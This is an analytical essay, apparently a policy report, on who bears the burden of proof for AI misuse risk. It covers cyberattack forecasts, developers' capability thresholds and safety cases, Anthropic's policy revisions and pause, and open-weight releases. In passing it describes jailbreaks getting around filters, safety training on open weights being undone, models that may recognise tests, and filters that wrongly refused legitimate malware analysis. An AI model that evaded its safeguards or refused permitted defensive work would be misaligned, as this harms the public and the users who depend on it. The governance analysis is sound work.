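Warnings about cyberattacks have a better record. In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. In official British usage, that phrase means a probability of at least 95 percent. In May 2025 the NCSC predicted that by 2027 AI tools would make attackers better at exploiting *known* weaknesses. In June 2026 the NCSC and its counterparts in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months.

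The evidence of harm was still thin when Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned on 3 November 2026 of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that officials could point to a surge in the number of software flaws companies were finding and fixing, but that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit flaws at a matching rate. Three weeks later the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements are about slightly different things, but together they suggest that the attacks were already increasing while officials were still waiting for the data to show it.

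The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) described the same trend in an alert reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026). The FBI traced malicious use of Artex, a free program that uses a language model to run attacks, back to at least August. In one campaign, attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The developer removed Artex from the internet in October, but other people had already copied and adapted it. By the time the authorities had good evidence of harm, withdrawing the program therefore did little good.

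On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) described a wider shift to "largely automated cyberattacks" against critical infrastructure around the world. "Super intelligence" is the U.S. government's current term for AI. According to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026), the bureau did not name the targeted American agencies or announce any arrests.

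The NCSC's forecasts were right about the direction of change and the method, but less so about the timing. The 2024 forecast covered two years, which ended months before September 2026, so the autumn attacks cannot confirm it, although there may have been a smaller increase earlier. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that in June 2026 the agency thought attackers would probably be exploiting known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028. Something close to that began within months. A forecast that attacks will increase is also fairly easy to get right if it doesn't specify by how much.

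The attacks the NCSC saw in the autumn were faster and cheaper, but not new. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that gave them no new capability, and that ordinary security practice could have prevented nearly all of it. Such tools can still add risk by increasing the number of attacks. Suppose attackers break into 1 percent of the organisations they try. If AI lets them try 10,000 organisations for what it used to cost to try 1,000, they will have 100 victims instead of 10, although each attempt is no more likely to succeed. A study that compared success rates per attempt would miss the entire increase. The FBI also found that Artex let people with minimal technical skill run complex attacks on many targets at once, which is uplift even if experts could already do the same.

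### From capability to harm

KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC announced "a significant step up in cyber capability" on 1 December, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. The attackers that autumn had combined free attack software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, and had not needed a record-breaking result. How much harm people do with AI depends on what the best model can do, but also on AI's price, how easy others have made it to use, and how many people want to attack. An analyst who extrapolates test scores may therefore predict the next model's abilities correctly and still be wrong about when and how people will be hurt.

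The record of cyber misuse is decent evidence that people will misuse capable AI where misuse is easy and profitable, but only weak evidence about biological weapons. There are more obstacles between capability and harm in biology, and hardly anyone stands to gain from an epidemic, while thousands of criminals make money from stolen data.

People can also pick the case that suits their argument. In December 2026 an opponent of restrictions can cite GPT-2 and a supporter can cite cyberattacks, both already knowing how their example turned out. Whether a warning seems right also depends on when it is judged. In the summer of 2026, before anyone had reported the rise, the NCSC's 2024 warning might have looked like another false alarm. To learn how often such warnings are right, researchers would have to list every warning made in a given year, including those forgotten because nothing happened.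 They would also have to allow for warnings that led people to fix the problem, since these look mistaken afterwards.

Forecasters can avoid some of this by stating in advance what would lower their estimate and by how much, so that a regulator can later check whether they kept to it. Active Site wanted its panel to record, before the result came out, how each possible outcome would change their estimates of the danger. A forecast with such a commitment deserves more weight than a number alone, and a regulator could reasonably require one before using the forecast to justify a burdensome restriction. A credible forecast with its reasons attached should be enough to justify a safeguard that is easy to adopt or a request for more test results.

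## How AI companies' capability thresholds assign the burden

AI companies have made similar advance commitments about their own models. A typical safety policy names a dangerous ability, describes how the company will test for it, and lists the safeguards the company will add once a model has it. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund's analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Because the companies write and apply these policies themselves, the wording shows which error a developer prefers to risk when its tests are inconclusive.

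### "Shown" and "ruled out"

Suppose a company's testers think there is a 30 percent chance that a new model could give novices substantial help toward a biological weapon. A policy might require safeguards once the company has *shown* that the model has this ability, or it might require them unless the company has *ruled it out*. If "shown" means more likely than not and "ruled out" means a chance below 10 percent, only the second policy requires safeguards for this model. The two policies differ only when the testers' estimate is from 10 to 50 percent.

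Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) let the company keep its ordinary safeguards only if it "ruled out" that a model had reached a capability threshold. The main misuse threshold was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had to map the likely routes to catastrophe and produce strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. It had to test versions without safety training, since attackers might get around that training, and forecast whether the results would hold until the next tests. If it could not show all this, it promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated a "substantial period" when a model was not demonstrably close to the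 threshold but nobody could rule the danger out.

Anthropic could still sell a model that failed this test, but only with stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring, and protection against theft of the model. Anthropic then bore a second burden of proof. It had to show that the safeguards worked, and in particular that attackers were "highly unlikely" to consistently get information that would greatly increase their ability to cause a catastrophe. If it could not, it had to restrict the release, a much heavier penalty than adding safeguards.

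The burden did not apply to every model or every danger. Anthropic ran the full assessment only on models notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed. It defined this as a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, or six months of other improvements. Smaller upgrades needed no further testing, so the company in effect presumed them safe. Version 2.2 set no threshold for cyberattacks and listed them only as a subject for continuing study, so an employee who wanted stronger safeguards against hacking had to argue for them without relying on the "ruled out" rule.

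A threshold can also depend on a forecast. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) counts its threshold for automated AI research as crossed if, among other conditions, the company observes *or expects* a doubling of the rate of AI progress. A misuse threshold with the same wording could require safeguards before any trial had found uplift, as long as the company itself expected uplift.

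Whether a model reaches a threshold also depends on what it is compared with. OpenAI's equivalent policy, the 2025 Preparedness Framework, compares the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021. For its threshold on new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, version 3.4 uses as its baseline a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date prevents a company from comparing each model with last month's, finding a small difference every time, and never reaching the threshold.

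### Early warnings and safety margins

Good safeguards take months to build, so a company needs to know in advance that a model is approaching a threshold. One method is to test for an easier ability that models should acquire first. Anthropic used the ability to do many software tasks that take people two to eight hours as a checkpoint on the way to automating AI research. As long as a model failed at those tasks, the company considered the research thresholds ruled out. Once a model succeeds, the checkpoint can no longer rule out that it has crossed a threshold, and the company has to start harder tests.

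Another method is to leave a buffer. Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between a model that passed its tests and the dangerous level. If the company tested again after every fourfold increase, no model should have reached that level between tests. But in October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not predict the buffer with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). It replaced the fixed number with informal forecasts.

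A safety margin below a capability threshold works like a lower standard of proof for adding safeguards, since some models within the margin will be harmless. But Anthropic's experience suggests that nobody can yet measure how far a model is from a threshold, so the size of the margin is a judgement that someone with an interest in the result can adjust.

### The decisions of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It had not determined that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) reports that more than nine months later, despite a large effort that included a randomised trial, the company still lacked "compelling evidence" that the risk was high. The post gives only the personal views of Karnofsky, who helped invent this kind of policy in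 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's. If the policy had required safeguards only once the company had shown that a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had no duty to add them during those nine months.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer. Under its framework, OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if the model can give novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI stated in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but treated it as High as a precaution and added the corresponding safeguards. The definition of High has no rule for doubtful cases, so OpenAI had to decide how to handle the uncertainty, whereas Anthropic's written policy already covered this.

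Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets an alert threshold below each "critical capability level", meant to warn the company before a model reaches that level. An alert works much like a prima facie case in court. In August 2025, the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, without concluding that the model had reached the critical level.

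All three companies released their models, so even the strictest of these rules worked as a requirement for safeguards, not as a ban. The safeguards took a lot of work. Karnofsky recounts that Anthropic's staff had to build the filters into its products, deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, and get other companies that sell access to the models to run the same filters. Karnofsky remains "pretty uncertain" whether resistance to jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) was worth this effort, but believes Anthropic would not have achieved it without something very much like the policy. That is decent evidence that assigning the burden to a developer can change its behavior, at least when the developer can meet the requirement.

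### Safety cases

A developer that has to rule out a danger can set out its reasoning in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends this method, which operators of nuclear plants and aircraft already use. The developer states an objective, argues that the system meets it, gives the evidence, and specifies the conditions under which the argument holds. Reviewers initially assume that the system is unsafe, so the developer bears the burdens of both production and persuasion.

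In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a chance of 1 in 10 million or more per year that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The median forecast for a major human-caused outbreak is 0.2 percent a year, which is 20,000 times that threshold. To stay below the threshold, a developer would have to argue that its model accounted for less than 1/20,000 of the outbreak risk. No trial could measure such a small share directly, so the argument would depend on reasoning about what the model cannot do.

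In this kind of reasoning, called an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause serious harm because it lacks an ability that the harm requires. The argument is attractive because it can be simple. An attack takes many steps, and the developer needs to find only one essential step that attackers cannot complete alone or with the model's help. The argument also holds regardless of what attackers intend or how easily they get around the filters.

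Each improvement in the model can remove one of these obstacles. Once a model can answer written virology questions, its developer must rely instead on the difficulty of laboratory work or of obtaining materials, which is harder to test. Tests also become less convincing as models get better at recognising them. Eventually the developer has to argue that its safeguards will prevent misuse, which is much harder to prove.

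If a filter stops 99 percent of attempts to get around it, someone who makes 100 independent attempts still has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic's standard concerns attackers who can get dangerous information *consistently*, because a single success does not give an attacker a weapon. A company that spots a successful trick can also block it. But the developer has to predict what determined people will try, and its evidence that the protections work weakens whenever they find a new method. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says that the company cannot guarantee that its protections will keep working against "continually adaptive attackers".

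Critics also argue that safety cases can give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. A safety case at least exposes the assumptions behind a decision, unlike a bare statement that a model is below a threshold.

### From ruling out danger to a "strong argument"

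Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Karnofsky blames part of the trouble on a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but cannot yet make a compelling case that it is high. The people who designed these policies had imagined that a model would visibly cross a single line, early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to persuade governments to act. Claude Opus 4 instead entered the grey zone, and Karnofsky expects Anthropic to stay there for a long time.

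The grey zone is a serious problem for a company that accepts the burden of proving its models safe when everyone else expects proof of danger. Anthropic's old policy could require a pause because nobody had shown a model to be safe. Rivals and governments would then ask for evidence that the model was dangerous, and Anthropic would have none. Karnofsky thinks that such a pause would look like crying wolf, and that the early policies overestimated policymakers' willingness to assume that AI is dangerous until proven safe.

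Anthropic's stated reason for the change is a collective action problem. According to version 3.0, a careful company that paused alone would let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The table compares how the two versions treat misuse.

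| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the evidence | Anthropic | Anthropic, with outside review of some reports |
| Who has to be convinced | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people, plus the board and a trust if risks from rivals' models are a major reason to proceed |
| How strong the case must be | "Strong evidence" that the model lacks the skills, or proof that ASL-3 safeguards work | A "strong argument" for safety, as a recommendation to all developers |
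| What happens if the case fails | Stronger safeguards, then a restricted release | Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 safeguards, reports the risk and can proceed |

For known types of weapons, Anthropic's policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. The developer still bears the burden of persuasion, but the policy does not define "strong", and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. A reviewer who wants 90 percent confidence and one who wants 99.9 percent could reach opposite conclusions about the same argument. Anthropic would prefer outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate, but it does not hold back its own releases until one does.

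The company kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain them. The measures that became recommendations were mostly future ones, such as security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model. The company also dropped its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It still promises to delay a model that could dramatically speed up AI research if the company has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors can make strong arguments for safety that it cannot yet match. Neither promise would apply to a model that was dangerous only because of its biological capabilities.

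Williams and Freund point out that the old commitments were already conditional, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. They see the change partly as a shift in the default, from strict safeguards that Anthropic would relax if others did not follow to weaker ones that it strengthens if others do. If nobody knows what rivals are doing, the strict safeguards stay in place under the old rule but not under the new one.

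Anthropic has revised the policy four more times. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy does not require a pause. In May it rewrote the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Under version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" expert teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under the May wording, which July's version 3.4 keeps, a model meets it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit, with damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The new wording covers smaller catastrophes and gives testers something more definite to look for. But a model could help a team a great deal without replacing such a specialist, so the threshold may be harder to reach in that respect.

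### The incentive not to declare a threshold crossed

Whoever decides whether a model has crossed a threshold may care about the consequences of the decision. Suppose a policy requires action unless the chance of danger is below 10 percent, and a company's honest estimate is 12 percent. Nobody has much reason to argue over two percentage points if the required action is a filter. But if it is a year without new models, those two points could be worth billions of dollars, and the company will give more weight to small doubts about the tests.

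Karnofsky describes feeling "an enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required a pause or slowdown that could have been extremely damaging to the company, with little visible benefit to the public. Such pressure can do the most damage when assessments are subjective, and even before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic had reported that ruling out one of its AI research thresholds was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

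Putting the burden of proof on a developer therefore works poorly if the developer also judges whether it has met the burden and the penalty for failing is very large. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy reduces the pressure to conclude that the burden has been met by removing most of the penalty. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and can describe a risk as high without automatically having to stop. Anthropic may report risks more honestly as a result, but a finding of high risk also has less effect. Keeping the penalty and having someone independent make the decision would address the same problem, though Anthropic could not easily arrange that alone.

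In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers the new policy a plan rather than a set of commitments. He objects that nothing in it has to happen before a release, and that a company can always convince itself if the matter is important enough to it: "They decide what is a good argument." He also notes that the promises about competitors omit what may be the most likely situation, a strong rival with worse safeguards. But he accepts that a government with the power to reject any argument could abuse that power, and he offers no solution beyond more concrete rules.

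Williams and Freund were also critical at first. They still think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their policies without publishing more in return. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. If Anthropic had left the commitment in its policy and then used the exception for reckless rivals, it would have had a reason to argue that its own model added little risk even when that was false.

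### The November 2026 pause

Nine months after Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several pauses in an essay on 30 November 2026. The company had stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters, because they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Separately, it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei calls that delay "very substantial" for such a close race.

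In the release decision, the burden was to show that the safeguards worked. The new models were withheld from the public because their filters had fallen short of a standard. Amodei did not claim that anyone had shown the models to be dangerous in an attacker's hands. This is stricter than what the companies did in 2025, when they responded to doubt about a model by adding safeguards and releasing it.

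It also weakens the prediction that a company will never make a large sacrifice on its own. In February, Karnofsky doubted that any leading developer would significantly slow development because of a policy like this one. But the public can't rely much on a voluntary pause. Version 3.4 commits Anthropic only to "strongly consider" pausing in cases like this, so Anthropic can also decide when its filters are good enough to end the pause.

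### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

A reader who learns that the filters were below "the standard that we believe more capable models require" cannot tell whether the pause was overdue or unnecessary. To judge that, the reader would need the standard, the test results, and some idea of what the models can do without filters. Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations of AI companies but writes here in a personal capacity, made the general point two months earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026). Cotra argues that companies' safety claims are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that more auditors would not solve this because they would have too little concrete evidence to audit.

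Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Other scientists would still have to trust that an investigator was not lying, but they could make the difficult judgements themselves. Competitors could copy methods that work. Outsiders, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than employees do from going faster, could argue for a different balance between safety and speed. The public could see which investigators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies that invited them.

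Cotra was writing about the danger that people lose control of AI. The argument also applies to misuse, except that a full account of how a model helped someone with a dangerous virus could itself help an attacker. A company can reasonably publish a study's design, effect size and margin of error while showing the dangerous details only to vetted reviewers. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by giving METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access", CyberScoop reports. This access moves part of the burden of production to people who don't profit directly from a release, though they can persuade the public only if the company lets them publish what they find.

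Anthropic's rules on outside review are weaker for misuse than for other risks. Under version 3.4 of its rules, the company must arrange a review only if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report omits important information. A model whose only danger was biological misuse would not require a review, even if the company withheld important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can request a review of any report but may keep the result private.

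## What each view requires at each stage of capability

The four views agree about some AI models and conflict over others, depending on what the tests show. Suppose a company develops a family of models over several years and runs them on its own servers. Before each release, people worry that the model will at least double novices' chances of completing the laboratory work behind a biological weapon. The evidence changes as the models improve:

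- Tests show no ability. The earliest model gets most written virology questions wrong, and testers who try hard to get useful advice from it fail.
- The evidence is unclear. A later model outscores experts on the written questions, but a trial the size of Active Site's finds no significant effect.
- A trial shows the ability, and the safeguards work. The next model triples novices' success in a larger trial. With its filters on, skilled testers rarely get useful help.
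- A trial shows the ability, and the safeguards fail. The newest model is at least as capable, and testers routinely get around its filters.

Each view has several versions. The table uses the Benzene standard for the evidence-first view and a fixed limit (a doubling of novices' success) for the precautionary view. For the de minimis view, it uses the FDA's approach, in which the developer must show that a risk is negligible.

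| Evidence | Evidence-first | Precautionary | Cost-benefit | De minimis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ability | Regulator must show a significant risk, more likely than not. If inconclusive: release. | Developer must rule out a doubling with 95% confidence. If inconclusive: test further. | Neither side has a standing burden. The costs of error set the standard. If inconclusive: act on the best estimate. | Developer must show with 95% confidence that the risk is below the floor. If inconclusive: weigh it like any other risk. |
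| Unclear | Same burden. If inconclusive: release. | Same burden. If inconclusive: add safeguards or withhold. | Same rule, applied to each possible measure separately. | Same burden, which a null result rarely meets. |
| Ability, working safeguards | Regulator must show that a significant risk remains, more likely than not. If inconclusive: release with safeguards. | Developer must show with 95% confidence that the safeguards hold. If inconclusive: vetted users only. | Same rule, applied to the remaining risk and each further measure. | Developer must show that the remaining risk is below the floor. If inconclusive: weigh it. |
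| Ability, failing safeguards | Regulator has met its burden unless the developer can answer the evidence. If it can't: withhold. | Developer must repair the safeguards and show that they hold. If inconclusive: withhold. | Withhold if the expected harm exceeds the benefits lost. If inconclusive: act on the best estimate. | Developer must show that almost nobody would attempt an attack. If inconclusive: weigh the risk. |

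### Where the views agree and conflict

Every view lets the developer release the model that lacks the ability, and even the precautionary burden is easy to meet. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that tests of a model's behaviour cannot establish broad claims, such as the absence of hidden objectives, but are often adequate to show narrow limits on ability. A model that can't answer the written questions is unlikely to guide a novice through the laboratory work. However, the result depends on how hard the testers tried. Capability tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, as *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) points out, so a more skilful user may get more out of it.

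The views conflict when the evidence is unclear. After a null result like Active Site's, someone who began with even odds on a doubling would still give it a 28 percent chance. On the evidence-first view, the regulator has not shown that the danger probably exists, so the developer may release the model. On the precautionary view, the developer has not met its burden of proof because the trial could not exclude a doubling, so the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. Supporters of the de minimis view can't dismiss a risk that nobody has shown to be small, so they need one of the other views to decide what to do about it.

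A regulator might object that a 28 percent chance of a doubling is a significant risk and so satisfies the Benzene standard. But the 28 percent comes largely from the even starting odds, which reflected ignorance. If odds based on ignorance can establish a significant risk, a regulator could meet its burden for almost any danger that nobody has studied. Much of the conflict is over whether doubt about AI's effect is part of the risk or a failure to prove one.

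Once a trial has shown that a model can aid misuse, no reasonable person wants to remove working filters, but people still disagree about who must prove that the filters work well enough. If the filter tests are inconclusive, the model stays on general sale under the evidence-first view but is limited to vetted customers under the precautionary view. A supporter of the cost-benefit view would ask whether another layer of protection is worth its cost.

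When the safeguards fail, all four views normally support holding the model back, but this agreement depends on the model adding real danger to what people can already get. It may not hold if the company has evidence that hardly anyone would attempt an attack, or that a rival already sells an equally capable model with filters no better than the company's. In the second case, withholding the model would be a large loss to its users and prevent little harm.

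### Why the same evidence can justify a filter but not a ban

On the cost-benefit view, a measure needs less evidence if a false alarm would do less damage. After a false alarm, a filter would refuse some scientists until the company adjusted it, while a ban would deprive everyone of the model for as long as the ban lasted. A regulator can therefore require the filter and reject the ban on the same evidence about the model.

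Measures that take little effort also help a developer make its next decision. A developer that monitors a hosted model learns how often people ask for dangerous help and how they try to get around the filters. It learns much less from a model it has withheld. If it also starts building safeguards while its models are still harmless, as METR advises, it won't have to choose between an untested filter and a long delay when a trial gives a worrying result.

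Most supporters of the evidence-first view should accept this reasoning, since they want stronger evidence for heavier burdens. However, filters can still block legitimate work. After a breach at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, closed American models refused to analyse the attacker's code. The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, reviewed more than 17,000 actions instead. GLM-5.2 is open-weight, which means anyone can download its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The investigators had a legitimate reason to ask about malicious code, but the filters blocked their requests as they would an attacker's. Giving vetted defenders access would reduce this problem, but only if a company can approve them before the emergency.

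### Hosted models and published weights

A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but doing so can hurt people who did nothing wrong. On 12 June 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide, as Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). The next day the Chinese developer Zhipu, also called Z.AI, released GLM-5.2 and cited the shutdown as evidence that customers could not rely on American models. Anthropic later restored Fable 5.

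Withdrawing a model doesn't take back dangerous instructions that someone has already obtained, or any copies that thieves have already made. But nobody can withdraw weights at all once they are published, whereas a developer that keeps a model on its servers can still publish the weights later.

Publishing a model's weights also changes how the table applies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, explains that users can undo a model's safety training with a small number of harmful examples. Some methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge fail after further training on as few as ten *unrelated* examples. The download also doesn't include filters that run on the company's servers. Publishing a hosted model that has a dangerous ability and working safeguards will therefore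 usually leave the ability intact and cause the safeguards to fail.

The most durable protection Tse and colleagues describe is removing hazardous material from the data before training, so that the model never learns it. Models trained this way resist later tampering much better and do no worse on unrelated tasks. The defence is incomplete, because a user can still give the model the missing information. But it gives open developers a way to satisfy the precautionary view, by showing that the dangerous ability is absent even after an expert has retrained the model to bring it out.

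Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open model by the most that a well-resourced group could get it to do, and to set its capability thresholds lower than those for a hosted model. Most ordinary users could not retrain the model to remove its safeguards, but one professional team could do so and publish the result for everyone else.

### The 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, performed nearly as well as the best American models, and U.S. officials were reportedly considering restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models. On 24 July Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urged Washington to avoid "premature restrictions". OpenAI and Google signed it within days, leaving Anthropic as the most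 prominent holdout, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

The letter concedes that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that many independent teams will find more flaws than a few companies would. It asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which puts the burden of persuasion on those who want restrictions. Brookings, a think tank, complains that calls to restrict Chinese models usually cite "little to no supporting evidence". Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* adds that the research it had cited to the government found no evidence that open models are more vulnerable to misuse than closed ones. This lack of evidence settles the matter in favour of publication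 only for someone who already places the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

A better argument for openness is that releasing a model adds little marginal risk if attackers can get an equally good one elsewhere. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge, and that other open models did about as well. Anyone publishing a similar model then could fairly say that it added little risk.

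Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns this argument into a model of who gains from publication. Suppose people without access find an adequate substitute at a constant rate *λ* per year. The share still without one after *t* years is

*e*^(−*λt*)

and these are the people to whom publication gives something new. Commey's baseline assumes rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, which correspond to average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, 39 percent of the attackers and 50 percent of the defenders would still lack a substitute, so withholding the model would hold back more defenders than attackers.

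The same formula supports caution about amateurs. People with no other route to a comparable model have a rate near zero, so publication gives almost all of them access they would otherwise lack. The marginal-risk argument is therefore stronger for cyberattacks by professional criminals, who can steal or buy access, than for biological attacks by lone novices. The rates are also assumptions. Commey compares hosted access, early access for defenders followed by publication, publication with safeguards, and publication with minimal restrictions, and finds that each is best under some assumptions.

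Early access works only if defenders finish protecting themselves before attackers find a substitute and before the weights become public. Suppose the weights become public after six months, and attackers find substitutes at Commey's baseline rate. Defenders then have about a 74 percent chance of finishing in time if they need three months on average, but only about 12 percent if they need three years. A software company can often fix a flaw within three months, but developing, making and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer.

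Amodei relied on this difference in a statement for Anthropic on 27 July, fearing that a capable model could help someone quickly weaponise a pandemic virus, while defending against the virus would take years even in the best case. Amodei opposed a ban on open weights. The statement called for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release, and argued that the tests should establish whether open models are riskier. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses the company of opposing everything that makes open-weight models good, and warns that restrictions would leave developers building on non-American tools.

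Testing every model is fairer than banning one kind, but a hosted model could pass because of filters that an open model with the same abilities could not rely on. Critics see this as a hidden ban on open models. The unequal results also accurately reflect the difference in risk, at least where no comparable open model already exists.

That exception can grow because each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Bengio and colleagues warn that increases in risk that each look acceptable can compound into a large total. Using a fixed comparison date, as some companies' policies do, would prevent this, but it would also make a developer answer for risks that its rivals created.

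An older legal argument also favours a stricter standard. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites Judge Weeramantry, who dissented in a case about French nuclear tests. He thought it logical to reverse the burden of proof when damage may be irreversible and the party causing the threat holds most of the information. This argument fits open-weight models only until the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then test the model. The results may help with defences or with the next release, but they come too late to stop the current one.

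### A burden that grows with capability

Official bodies in Britain and the United States recognise that restricting open release is one of the strongest safeguards available, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* finds no clear mechanism for deciding when to use it. Remler (2026), in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, rejects both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. One way to decide between such extremes is to increase the developer's duties as its models improve:

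1. Below a set amount of training compute, the developer owes nothing. Koessler and colleagues recommend compute as a first filter because it is easy to measure.
2. Above that amount, the developer publishes standard test results. A regulator that wants a restriction must justify it.
3. Once a model matches experts on written tests, the developer must also help outsiders run trials, report misuse and prepare filters. The regulator still has to justify withholding the model.
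4. At a named point, the burden of persuasion shifts, and the developer must show that its safeguards keep the risk below a stated limit.

Fixing the responses in advance makes people decide, before a company has a finished product to sell, how much risk they will accept. But people who disagree about how to treat unclear evidence will also disagree about the point at which the burden should shift. If it shifts only when a trial *shows* the ability, the company in the example may sell its model with a filter, because the evidence is unclear. If it shifts when the developer can no longer *rule out* the ability, the company must first prove that its safeguards work.

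The point at which the burden shifts could reasonably depend on whether a release can be reversed. For a hosted model, the burden could shift when a trial shows the ability, because the company can tighten the filters or withdraw the model if later evidence is bad. For published weights, it could shift as soon as the developer cannot rule the ability out. After a trial like Active Site's, the company could offer its model through its own servers but could not yet publish the weights. Open developers would face a stricter standard on the same evidence, but keeping the model hosted would preserve the chance to correct a mistake.

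Developers can also release a model in stages. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises them to start with hosted or restricted access and release the weights only if no substantial harm appears over a sufficient period. Z.AI did something similar with GLM-5.3, according to the framework it co-wrote. The company first had vetted security partners test the model, then gave other users access through its servers, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations.

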